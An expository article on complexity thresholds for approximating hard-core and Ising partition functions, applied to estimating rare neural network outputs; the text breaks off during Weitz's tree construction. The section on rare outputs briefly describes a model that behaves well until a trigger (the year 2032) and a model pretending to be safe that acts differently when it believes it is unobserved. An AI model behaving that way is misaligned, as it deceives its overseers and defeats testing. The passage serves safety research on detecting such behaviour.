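# Hardness thresholds for approximating partition functions, and what they suggest about estimating rare neural network outputs

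## Partition functions, approximate counting and rare outputs

A partition function, written $Z$, is the sum of the weights of all the configurations of a system. Physicists introduced it to describe matter made of many interacting particles, where dividing a configuration's weight by $Z$ gives its probability. Computer scientists use the same kind of sum to count the solutions of a puzzle. The number of configurations grows exponentially with the size of the system, so adding up the weights one by one soon becomes impossible, and $Z$ has to be estimated. For some models, the difficulty of estimating $Z$ changes abruptly at a critical value of one parameter, which physicists already knew as the location of a phase transition. Fast algorithms can estimate $Z$ to any accuracy below this value, but above it no fast algorithm can do so on every input unless a widely held assumption of computer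 science is false.

More recently, some AI safety researchers have begun trying to estimate the probability that a neural network produces an output it gives perhaps once in a billion inputs. Like a partition function, this probability is a sum over an enormous number of cases. This raises the question of whether networks also have easy and hard regimes, and whether physicists' approximation methods work on them.

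### Independent sets and spins

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of vertices. Two vertices joined by an edge are neighbours. The maximum degree of a graph, $\Delta$, is the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. An independent set is a set of vertices in which no two are neighbours.

The hard-core model is a probability distribution over the independent sets of a graph. It began as a model of a gas whose particles cannot overlap, so that a particle at one vertex keeps the neighbouring vertices empty. An independent set $I$ with $|I|$ vertices has weight $\lambda^{|I|}$, where the positive number $\lambda$ is the fugacity. The partition function and the probability of each set are

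$$Z_G(\lambda)=\sum_{I}\lambda^{|I|},\qquad \mu(I)=\frac{\lambda^{|I|}}{Z_G(\lambda)}.$$

Physicists call $\mu$ the Gibbs distribution. At $\lambda=1$ every independent set has weight 1, so $Z$ is the number of independent sets. Raising $\lambda$ shifts probability towards larger sets.

The four-cycle, a square with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around it, is small enough to do by hand. The empty set is independent and has weight 1. Each of the four single vertices is an independent set of weight $\lambda$. Of the six pairs, four are edges, which leaves the two diagonals $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, each of weight $\lambda^2$. Any three vertices include an edge. So

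$$Z=1+4\lambda+2\lambda^2,$$

which is 7 at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=10$ it is 241, and the two diagonals account for 200 of that.

The Ising model, originally a model of magnets, puts a spin of $+1$ or $-1$ at every vertex. Each edge contributes a factor $\exp(\beta\sigma\sigma')$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the spins at its two ends. The weight of a configuration is the product of these factors. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the sign convention in which a positive $\beta$ makes the model ferromagnetic, so that neighbours tend to agree, and a negative $\beta$ makes it antiferromagnetic, so that neighbours tend to differ. On the square, two of the sixteen configurations have all spins equal, two alternate around the ring, and the remaining twelve have exactly two edges with unequal ends. Summing the weights gives $Z=2e^{4\beta}+12+2e^{-4\beta}$.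 Swapping the sign of $\beta$ leaves $Z$ unchanged, but only because spins can alternate all the way around a square. On a triangle, at least two of the three spins must agree, so when $\beta$ is negative at least one edge always contributes the smaller factor, $e^{\beta}$.

### What counts as a good estimate

Computing $Z$ exactly is infeasible for almost all of these models. As Sly (2010) notes in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, counting independent sets exactly is #P-hard even on graphs of maximum degree 3. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when a computer can quickly check any proposed solution, and a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would solve all of them. Trees, which are graphs without cycles, are an exception because a computer can count their independent sets in time proportional to their size. For general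 graphs, the interesting question is whether a fast algorithm can approximate $Z$.

An estimate $\hat Z$ is a multiplicative approximation with error $\varepsilon$ if

$$(1-\varepsilon)Z\le\hat Z\le(1+\varepsilon)Z.$$

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is a deterministic algorithm that approximates a quantity to within relative error $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. The randomised version, an FPRAS, has to succeed only with a fixed probability, such as the 3/4 used in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026). Running it repeatedly and taking the median makes the probability of failure as small as desired.

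For the hard-core model, approximating $Z$ to within any relative error $\varepsilon > 0$ is hardly more demanding than approximating it to within a factor of 2. If we treat $k$ separate copies of a graph as one graph, the maximum degree stays the same and the partition function becomes $Z^k$. An algorithm that approximates $Z^k$ to within a factor of 2 therefore gives $Z$ to within a factor of $2^{1/k}$, and at $k=100$ that is an error below 1%. Many of the physicists' methods are designed for a weaker goal, a small error in $\log Z$ per vertex. On a graph of 1,000 vertices, an error of 0.01 per vertex means a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in $Z$.

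The evidence that some of these problems have no FPRAS comes from NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Because an FPRAS is randomised, the hardness theorems assume that NP ≠ RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that never gives a false "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than RP, but nobody has proved it. Sly's theorem states that, just above a critical fugacity that depends on $\Delta$, there is no FPRAS for the hard-core partition function unless NP = RP.

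An NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, for the standard NP-hard problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of three-variable constraints. Its running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$, and it also counts the solutions. OpenAI has a similar counting algorithm. Ju and colleagues point out that such algorithms compute the exact hard-core partition function of a graph of fixed degree in time $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This running time is still far above polynomial, so NP ≠ RP remains as plausible as before. There is also no practical gain so far. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with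 a bounded number of constraints per variable, it guarantees no speed-up over brute force on any input that anyone could write down.

### Estimating Z one vertex at a time

The empty set has weight 1, so its probability under the Gibbs distribution is exactly $1/Z$. Weitz (2006), in *Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold*, uses this fact to turn counting into a series of questions about single vertices. List the vertices as $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The probability that all of them are empty is the probability that $v_1$ is empty, times the probability that $v_2$ is empty given that $v_1$ is, and so on:

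$$\frac1Z=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\left[v_i\text{ empty}\mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}\text{ empty}\right].$$

Knowing that a vertex is empty has the same effect as deleting it from the graph. Each factor is therefore a marginal probability, meaning the probability of a given state at one vertex, in a smaller graph. For the square at $\lambda=1$ the product is

$$\frac57\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac17.$$

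The numbers 7, 5, 3 and 2 are the counts of independent sets in the square, the three-vertex path left after removing vertex 1, the single edge left after also removing vertex 2, and the last vertex. The product is called telescoping because each numerator cancels the next denominator.

To get $Z$ within a relative error $\varepsilon$, it is enough to know each factor within about $\varepsilon/(2n)$. We can estimate the factors by sampling from the Gibbs distributions of the smaller graphs. A vertex is occupied with probability at most $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so every factor is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, and on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate it this accurately. Drawing independent sets until the empty one appears would instead take about $Z$ draws, which is exponentially many. The product replaces one very rare event with $n$ common ones, but it requires sampling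 under each condition in turn.

Good estimates of partition functions also give good estimates of marginals, because the probability that $v$ is empty equals $Z_{G-v}/Z_G$, where $G-v$ is the graph without $v$. An algorithm can then use marginals to sample, by deciding the first vertex at random with the right probability, deleting the vertices whose state this settles, and moving to the next remaining vertex. Estimating $Z$, estimating marginals and sampling from the Gibbs distribution are thus equivalent up to polynomial factors in running time. The same holds for the Ising model if the algorithm can handle graphs with some spins already fixed.

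### Rare outputs of a neural network

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the network version of the problem. Take a network $M$, a precisely specified distribution $D$ over its inputs, and a yes-or-no property $C$ of its outputs, with $C=1$ for "yes". The rare output probability is

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

in cases where $p$ is too small to measure by running the network on random inputs. In their experiments $M$ is a small language model and $C$ asks whether its top choice for the next word, or piece of a word, is one particular item. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same set-up with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

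Safety researchers want these numbers because a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. People query language models billions of times a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, so an output with a one-in-a-billion chance per query would turn up about daily. Conditions can also change after release. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers usually look for such failures by adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model on them, but this only helps with the inputs they find. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues that a model pretending to be safe would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested. Its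 probability of doing something catastrophic in testing would be tiny but well above an honest model's, so a good estimate of $p$ could distinguish the two. The argument requires a detector that recognises a catastrophe at least some of the time, and the Center says it does not yet know how to build one.

The UK's AI Security Institute includes low-probability estimation in its research agenda. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study another form of the problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which estimates how often commercial models such as GPT-5.4 consume severe amounts of computing resources.

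The obvious method is to run the network on $N$ random inputs and report the fraction of hits. The number of hits has mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$, so for small $p$ the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Getting it down to $\delta$ takes

$$N\approx\frac{1}{p\,\delta^2}$$

runs. With $p=10^{-9}$ and an error of 10%, that is $10^{11}$ runs. A million runs would produce no hit at all in 999 attempts out of 1,000, and the estimate would be zero. All one can conclude from $N$ runs without a hit is that $p$ is probably below about $3/N$. Absolute accuracy is much cheaper, since 2,500 runs locate the probability to within about 0.01 for any network whatever, but an answer of "0.00, give or take 0.01" is no use to someone worried about one in a billion.

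The link with partition functions appears when the property consists of many constraints that must all hold at once. Let $x$ be a string of $n$ random bits, and let each $f_c(x)$ be 1 if the string satisfies constraint $c$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\prod_c f_c(x)\Big]=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\prod_c f_c(x).$$

The left side is the probability that a random string satisfies every constraint. The sum on the right is a partition function, in which each string is a configuration and the product is its weight. For the square, the four bits mark which vertices are in the set, and each edge forbids choosing both its ends. Seven of the sixteen strings satisfy every constraint, so the probability is 7/16. For other fugacities, if each vertex is chosen independently with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the probability of getting an independent set is $Z/(1+\lambda)^n$. Dividing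 each Ising edge factor by $e^{|\beta|}$ puts it between 0 and 1, so although Ising weights are not 0 or 1, the scaled factor can be used as the probability that the edge passes a biased coin flip.

The event becomes rare when there are many constraints, but rarity alone does not make its probability hard to compute. On a ring of 100 vertices, a random subset is independent with probability about $6\times10^{-10}$, and estimating this to within 10% by sampling would take about $1.6\times10^{11}$ subsets. But about a hundred additions give the exact answer, because the numbers of independent subsets for rings of 3, 4 and 5 vertices are 4, 7 and 11, and each later number is the sum of the previous two.

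Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes the same case for networks. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. About three million runs are enough for a rough estimate, whereas plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$. This reduction in runs depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times larger. Unless NP problems are easy, no fast method can find and exploit the relevant structure in every case, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary polynomial-time function is at least NP-hard.

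## A small network whose rare output is a hard-core partition function

A neural network with a single hidden layer can be built so that the probability of its rare output equals the hard-core partition function divided by an easily computed number. Theorems about estimating the partition function therefore also apply to estimating this probability, and vice versa.

### The edge-unit network

Take a graph with $n$ vertices. The network has one input bit $x_v$ for each vertex $v$, and each bit is independently 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. For each edge $uv$ it has one hidden unit,

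$$h_{uv}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u+x_v-1),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, a standard ingredient of neural networks, replaces negative numbers by 0. The hidden unit is 1 if both ends of its edge are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\sum h_{uv})$, with the sum running over all edges. It equals 1 if every hidden unit is 0, in which case the network "fires", and it equals 0 if any hidden unit is on.

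If $q=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the probability that the network fires is

$$p=\frac{Z_G(\lambda)}{(1+\lambda)^n}.$$

To prove this, let $I$ be the set of vertices whose bits are 1. All the hidden units are 0 exactly when $I$ contains no two neighbours, which means that $I$ is an independent set. The input that corresponds to $I$ has $|I|$ ones and $n-|I|$ zeros, so its probability is

$$q^{|I|}(1-q)^{n-|I|}=\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^{|I|}\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^{n-|I|}=\frac{\lambda^{|I|}}{(1+\lambda)^n}.$$

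Summing this over all independent sets gives the formula. Dividing one term by the total shows that, given that the network fires, the input for $I$ has probability $\lambda^{|I|}/Z$, so these inputs follow the Gibbs distribution.

For the four-cycle, the network has four inputs and four hidden units. The input 1010 turns on no hidden unit because vertices 1 and 3 are not neighbours, whereas 1100 turns on the unit for the edge between vertices 1 and 2. The network fires only on the inputs for the cycle's seven independent sets, so with fair bits ($q=1/2$, or $\lambda=1$) it fires with probability $7/16$, which matches the formula. At $\lambda=10$, where each bit is 1 with probability $10/11$, the probability of firing is $241/11^4$, or about 1.6%.

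On larger graphs the output can be very rare. Edges that share no vertex depend on different input bits, so their hidden units are independent, and each of them is 0 with probability $1-q^2$. If the graph has $M$ such disjoint edges, then

$$p\le(1-q^2)^M.$$

Suppose every vertex has exactly $\Delta$ neighbours, so there are $\Delta n/2$ edges. If we pick disjoint edges one at a time, each pick rules out at most $2(\Delta-1)$ others, so we can pick more than $n/4$. With 300 vertices and fair bits, $p$ is then at most $(3/4)^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{-10}$. Many edges need not make $p$ small if they overlap. The network for a star, in which one central vertex has 299 neighbours and there are no other edges, fires slightly more than half the time, because every hidden unit is off whenever the central bit is 0.

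### Which input distributions are easy

Since $(1+\lambda)^n$ is known, an estimate of $p$ with relative error $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of $Z$ with the same relative error, and vice versa. The theorems about the hard-core model cover all graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$, which for the network is the largest number of hidden units that any one input feeds. They place the boundary between easy and hard at

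$$\lambda_c=\frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}},\qquad q_c=\frac{\lambda_c}{1+\lambda_c},$$

the point at which distant vertices begin to influence the root of an infinite tree. For $\Delta=6$ this gives $\lambda_c=3125/4096\approx0.763$ and $q_c\approx0.433$.

Below $q_c$, Weitz's algorithm is an FPTAS for $p$, and the exponent in its running time depends on $\Delta$ and $q$. Sly proved that no FPRAS exists for $q$ just above $q_c$ unless NP = RP. *Improved Inapproximability Results for Counting Independent Sets in the Hard-Core Model* (Galanis, Ge and colleagues, 2011) extended this to every $q$ above $q_c$ when $\Delta$ is 3 or at least 6. Later proofs closed the remaining gaps for degrees 4 and 5.

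| $\Delta$ | $\lambda_c$ | $q_c$ | Fair bits ($q=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.800 | easy |
| 4 | 1.688 | 0.628 | easy |
| 5 | 1.053 | 0.513 | easy |
| 6 | 0.763 | 0.433 | hard |
| 7 | 0.597 | 0.374 | hard |

With fair bits, $p$ is the number of independent sets divided by $2^n$. Estimating it is easy if each input feeds at most five hidden units and hard if some inputs feed six. The degree-five case is only narrowly easy, because $\lambda=1$ is slightly below its threshold. Sly proved the hardness result for $\Delta=6$ and $\lambda=1$ separately, partly by computer. Earlier hardness proofs for fair bits covered only degrees of 25 and above.

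Raising $q$ changes the input distribution but not the network's weights. If every input feeds six hidden units, raising $q$ from 0.40 to 0.45 moves the network from a family with a fast algorithm to a family without one. Even very rare outputs can be on the easy side of this boundary. For example, with 1,000 such inputs and $q=0.40$, the network fires with probability below $2\times10^{-19}$.

"Hard" here describes the whole family of graphs. No fast algorithm handles every graph of maximum degree 6 at $q=0.45$, but many individual graphs, including all trees, are easy at any $q$. "Easy" refers only to approximation. With fair bits, an estimate with relative error below $2^{-(n+1)}$ could be rounded to the exact number of independent sets, which is #P-hard to compute. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026) includes the corresponding result for the Ising model, that approximating its partition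 function to a relative error of $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$ is #P-hard.

### How much accuracy is worth having

Someone worried about catastrophic outputs might accept a much cruder estimate, say within a factor of a million. Above the boundary, such an estimate is no easier to get, because the argument with separate copies still applies. With 1,400 copies of the graph, the network fires with probability $p^{1400}$, and estimating that probability to within a factor of $10^6$ gives $p$ to within about 1%.

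By contrast, an estimate can have a small additive error without any computation. For the network above with 300 inputs and fair bits, an estimate of 0 is off by at most $4\times10^{-10}$, but it is not within any multiplicative factor of the true value.

The same distinction matters when researchers score estimators. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-9}$. Under squared error, an estimate of 0 and an estimate of $2\times10^{-9}$ get exactly the same score, although one is useless and the other is off by only a factor of two. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true value $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

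$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. It is about 0.19 when the estimate is twice the true probability, 0.31 when it is half, and infinite when it is 0. Some estimators return 0 for the rarest outputs because they search for inputs that produce the output and find none. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula, but fitting it requires the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss that is large but finite at 0, so it needs no such adjustment.

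### Finding an example is a different problem

The all-zero input always makes the edge-unit network fire, so a search for bad inputs, as in adversarial training, would succeed at once. But above the boundary, estimating how often the network fires is NP-hard.

One input that fires gives only a very weak lower bound on $p$. In the network with 300 fair bits, the all-zero input contributes $2^{-300}$. A graph with 300 vertices and maximum degree 6 always has an independent set of at least 43 vertices, and every subset of an independent set is independent. This gives $2^{43}$ (almost nine trillion) inputs that fire, each easy to write down. Together they raise the lower bound to $2^{-257}$, about $4\times10^{-78}$, while the upper bound from disjoint edges is still $4\times10^{-10}$.

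Wu and Hilton's example of the reverse situation is a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that scrambles any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular chosen string, but the probability that a long random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about $2^{-256}$. So a method for finding examples need not help with estimating their probability, or vice versa.

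### Networks that can encode any formula

Deciding whether $p$ is positive is already NP-hard for networks in general, so there is no boundary to look for. The standard proof uses 3-SAT, in which each constraint, or clause, requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Each condition is that one variable has a specified value, true or false.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use one hidden unit for each clause,

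$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3),$$

where $\ell_i$ is $x$ if the clause asks for the variable $x$ to be true and $1-x$ if it asks for $x$ to be false. With 0-or-1 inputs, the unit is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network whose output fires only when all these units are 0 has $p>0$ exactly when the formula has a solution. This is so for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. A multiplicative approximation must return 0 when $p=0$ and something positive otherwise, so an FPRAS for such networks would solve 3-SAT and make NP equal to RP.

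The edge unit is a simpler form of the same device. A clause requiring $x_u$ or $x_v$ to be false gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-(1-x_u)-(1-x_v)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_u+x_v-1)$. The edge-unit network thus encodes a formula in which every clause requires at least one of two variables to be false. Setting every variable to false always satisfies such a formula, so $p$ is positive and the only question is how large it is. A threshold can appear only within a restricted family like this one.

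For real-valued inputs between 0 and 1, Sälzer and Lange add units that compute $|x_i-\tfrac12|$ and ask whether any input makes the sum of these units, minus the sum of the clause units, exactly $n/2$. Only strings of zeros and ones can reach this value. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used a different unit, which also let other values through. But a random real input equals a string of zeros and ones with probability 0, so $p$ can be 0 even when an input that reaches $n/2$ exists. Requiring only a value above $n/2-\tfrac14$ avoids the problem. Any input that meets this requirement is close to a string of zeros and ones that satisfies the formula, and if the formula has a solution, all inputs in a small region around it meet the requirement. Deciding whether $p>0$ is therefore NP-hard for uniformly random real inputs as well.

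The decision problem stays NP-hard under several natural restrictions on the network. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an extended version of Sälzer and Lange's work, proves this for networks in which every unit reads at most two others. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with many layers, only a few units in each, and a single real input between 0 and 1. The base-4 digits of that input can encode a list of true-or-false values, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Deciding whether some input gives a prescribed output is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) at width 4 and takes polynomial time at width 1. Widths 2 and 3 remain open. If the input must be one of the $2^n$ numbers that encode a list of $n$ values, the problem is already NP-complete at width 3, and counting the inputs that give output 0 is #P-complete.

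Limiting the total number of ReLU units does help. Sälzer and Lange point out that an algorithm can then try every combination of units being on or off and solve a system of linear inequalities for each. But the number of combinations doubles with each added unit, so this is only practical for very small networks.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

In the same year as Sly's theorem, Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, proved a hardness result for a type of neural network that is itself a physical model. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has $n$ visible units $x$ and $m$ hidden units $h$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Its parameters are a matrix $A$ and two vectors $a$ and $b$, and its partition function is

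$$Z=\sum_{h,x}\exp\left(h^{T}a+h^{T}Ax+b^{T}x\right).$$

This is an Ising model in which every edge joins a visible unit to a hidden one, edges can have different strengths, and each unit may have a bias towards $+1$ or $-1$. The probability the machine gives a visible string $x$ is the sum of the weights over all $h$, divided by $Z$. At the time, researchers were using RBMs as building blocks for training deep networks.

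Long and Servedio studied restricted Boltzmann machines with $n$ visible units, $n$ hidden units, no biases, and weights of absolute value at most $\psi(n)$, where $\psi$ is any function that grows faster than $n$. They proved that if P ≠ NP, there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the partition function $Z$ to within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon\psi(n)}$. Since $\psi(n)$ grows faster than $n$, this rules out even an error factor of $e^{Kn}$, for any constant $K$.

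The proof works by making one configuration dominate the sum. Let $M$ be the largest value of $h^{T}Ax$ over all configurations. The sum has $4^n$ terms, none larger than $e^M$, and one of them equals $e^M$, so

$$e^M\le Z\le 4^n e^M.$$

If $M$ is much larger than $n$, the factor $4^n$ has little effect, and even a coarse estimate of $Z$ determines $M$ to within a small percentage. Alon and Naor had already shown that approximating $M$ this closely is NP-hard. The difficulty is therefore in finding the best configuration, whereas in the edge-unit network with fair bits, every input that fires has the same weight and the difficulty is in counting them.

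The theorem also covers the probability of a single string. For a fixed $x$, the sum over the hidden units splits into a product with one factor per unit, so only the factor $1/Z$ is hard to compute. Estimating the probability of any string is therefore as hard as estimating $Z$. Long and Servedio proved a similar result for sampling: if NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can, for every machine, produce a distribution within total variation distance $1/12$ of the machine's own. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Today's language models avoid the problem for single strings because they compute a normalised probability for each successive piece of text and multiply these probabilities together. For them, the difficulty is summing over many possible inputs.

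Long and Servedio noted that the weights of RBMs in practice may be much smaller than those in their proof. Partition functions are also provably easy to approximate for some restricted families of RBMs. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes $\log Z$ to any fixed additive accuracy, and hence $Z$ to any fixed multiplicative accuracy. The machine must be ferromagnetic and have bounded degree, and every visible unit must have a bias towards $-1$ of at least some fixed strength.

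## The tree threshold and Weitz's algorithm

The formula for the critical fugacity $\lambda_c$ comes from a calculation on an infinite tree. It applies to ordinary graphs because Weitz showed how to build, for any vertex of any graph, a tree whose root is occupied with exactly the same probability as that vertex.

### The recursion on a tree

Let $R$ be the total weight of the independent sets that contain the root of a tree, divided by the total weight of those that do not. If the root is occupied with probability $p$, then $R=p/(1-p)$. Suppose the root has $k$ children, and let $R_i$ be the same ratio for the $i$-th child in its own subtree. An empty root leaves each child free to be occupied or empty. An occupied root contributes a factor $\lambda$ and forces every child to be empty, which keeps only a fraction $1/(1+R_i)$ of the weight of each subtree. Therefore

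$$R=\lambda\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+R_i}.$$

A leaf has no children, so its ratio is $\lambda$. A vertex whose state is fixed in advance has ratio $\infty$ if occupied and 0 if empty.

In the infinite $\Delta$-regular tree, every vertex below the root has one parent and $d=\Delta-1$ children. The root has one extra child, but this affects only the last step of the calculation, so we can ignore it when looking for the threshold. To see how much the distant parts of the tree matter, fix all the vertices $\ell$ levels below the root and work upwards. All vertices on the same level then have the same ratio, and moving up one level applies the function

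$$f(R)=\frac{\lambda}{(1+R)^d}.$$

For $\Delta=3$, where $d=2$ and $\lambda_c=4$, an empty boundary gives these ratios at the root:

| Levels down to the boundary | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 3.855 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.212 |
| 9 | 0.476 | 3.010 |
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.311 |
| Limit | 0.466 | 2.618 (odd), 0.382 (even) |

An occupied boundary forces the level above it to be empty, so it gives the same numbers one row later. The gap between neighbouring rows is therefore the effect of switching the whole boundary from empty to occupied. As the boundary moves farther away, this gap shrinks towards zero at $\lambda=1$ but not at $\lambda=5$, where the probability that the root is occupied stays close to 0.72 if the number of levels is odd and 0.28 if it is even.

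### Where the threshold comes from

The function $f$ is decreasing, so it has exactly one fixed point $\hat R$, where $\hat R=\lambda/(1+\hat R)^d$. Its slope there is

$$f'(\hat R)=-\frac{d\lambda}{(1+\hat R)^{d+1}}=-\frac{d\hat R}{1+\hat R}.$$

A small deviation from $\hat R$ at one level is multiplied by this slope at the next. The deviation changes sign each time, and it shrinks if $d\hat R/(1+\hat R)<1$, which is the same as $\hat R<1/(d-1)$. Since $\lambda=\hat R(1+\hat R)^d$ increases with $\hat R$, the critical fugacity is the value of $\lambda$ at $\hat R=1/(d-1)$:

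$$\lambda_c=\frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^d=\frac{d^d}{(d-1)^{d+1}}=\frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}}.$$

For large $\Delta$ this is close to $e/\Delta$, as *A simple proof of rapid mixing on random regular graphs beyond uniqueness* (2026) notes.

This argument covers only small deviations. To rule out a lasting effect of the boundary altogether, we also need to show that the ratios cannot settle into an alternation between two values $x\ne y$, with $x=f(y)$ and $y=f(x)$. For $\Delta=3$ this is quick. The two equations give $x(1+y)^2=y(1+x)^2$, which simplifies to $(x-y)(1-xy)=0$, so $y=1/x$. Substituting this back gives

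$$x+\frac1x=\lambda-2.$$

The sum of a positive number other than 1 and its reciprocal is always more than 2, so an alternation exists exactly when $\lambda>4$. Frank Kelly analyzed the same recursion in 1985 and obtained the corresponding result for every $\Delta$. The influence of the boundary vanishes with distance exactly when $\lambda\le\lambda_c$.

The condition is also equivalent to $dp<1$, where $p=\hat R/(1+\hat R)$ is the probability that a vertex is occupied when we ignore its parent. Chen and Jiang (2025), in *Improved Mixing of Critical Hardcore Model*, compare two copies of the tree level by level, one with the root occupied and one with it empty. Below an occupied vertex every child is empty, and below an empty one each child is occupied with probability $p$, so the copies disagree at each child of the root with probability $p$. Where they agree at a vertex, we can make everything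 below it identical. Each disagreement therefore produces $dp$ new ones on average. This average is less than one below the threshold, so the disagreements eventually die out, and it equals one at $\lambda_c$.

Above the threshold, the tree has two stable arrangements. One has crowded even levels and sparse odd levels, and the other has the reverse. Both satisfy the same local rules, and the boundary, however distant, determines which one holds at the root.

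### The antiferromagnetic Ising model

The same calculation works for the Ising model without an external field, meaning that no vertex has a built-in bias towards either spin. Let $R$ now be the weight with spin $+1$ at the root divided by the weight with spin $-1$. Each child contributes a factor

$$\frac{e^{\beta}R_i+e^{-\beta}}{e^{-\beta}R_i+e^{\beta}}.$$

The fixed point is $R=1$, since neither spin has an advantage. Near it, a small change in $\ln R_i$ changes $\ln R$ by $\tanh\beta$ times as much, and no other value of $R_i$ gives a larger multiplier in absolute terms. With $d$ children the slope is $d\tanh\beta$, so the threshold is

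$$(\Delta-1)\tanh|\beta|=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad |\beta|=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\Delta}{\Delta-2}.$$

This is 0.549 for $\Delta=3$ and 0.203 for $\Delta=6$. The influence of the boundary changes sign at each level when $\beta$ is negative, as in the hard-core model, and keeps its sign when $\beta$ is positive, so that a boundary of $+1$ spins pulls the root towards $+1$. The two cases are equivalent on a tree, as on the square, but not on graphs with odd cycles, and approximation stays easy in the ferromagnetic case.

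Chen, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Tilting Field Dynamics*, use one condition for all antiferromagnetic models with two states per vertex. Give an edge weight $a$ if both its ends are occupied, $b$ if both are empty and 1 otherwise. The recursion becomes

$$f(x)=\lambda\left(\frac{ax+1}{x+b}\right)^d,$$

and the threshold is again the point where $|f'|=1$ at the fixed point. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives the hard-core model, and $a=b=e^{2\beta}$ with $\lambda=1$ gives the Ising model without a field. When $b$ is greater than 1, a vertex with fewer neighbours can be more sensitive to distant conditions than one with more, so the maximum degree alone no longer identifies the worst case.

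### Turning a graph into a tree

On a graph with cycles the recursion fails, because the neighbours of a vertex $v$ can influence one another along paths that avoid $v$. To deal with this, Weitz replaces a vertex $v$ that has neighbours $u_1,\dots,u_k$ with copies $v_1,\dots,v_k$, joins $v_i$ only to $u_i$, and gives each copy the fugacity $\lambda^{1/k}$. When all the copies are occupied, their combined factor is $\lambda$ and every neighbour must be empty, exactly as when $v$ is occupied. When all the copies are empty, they do not constrain the neighbours. So the ratio for $v$ is the weight with all copies occupied divided by the weight with all copies empty.

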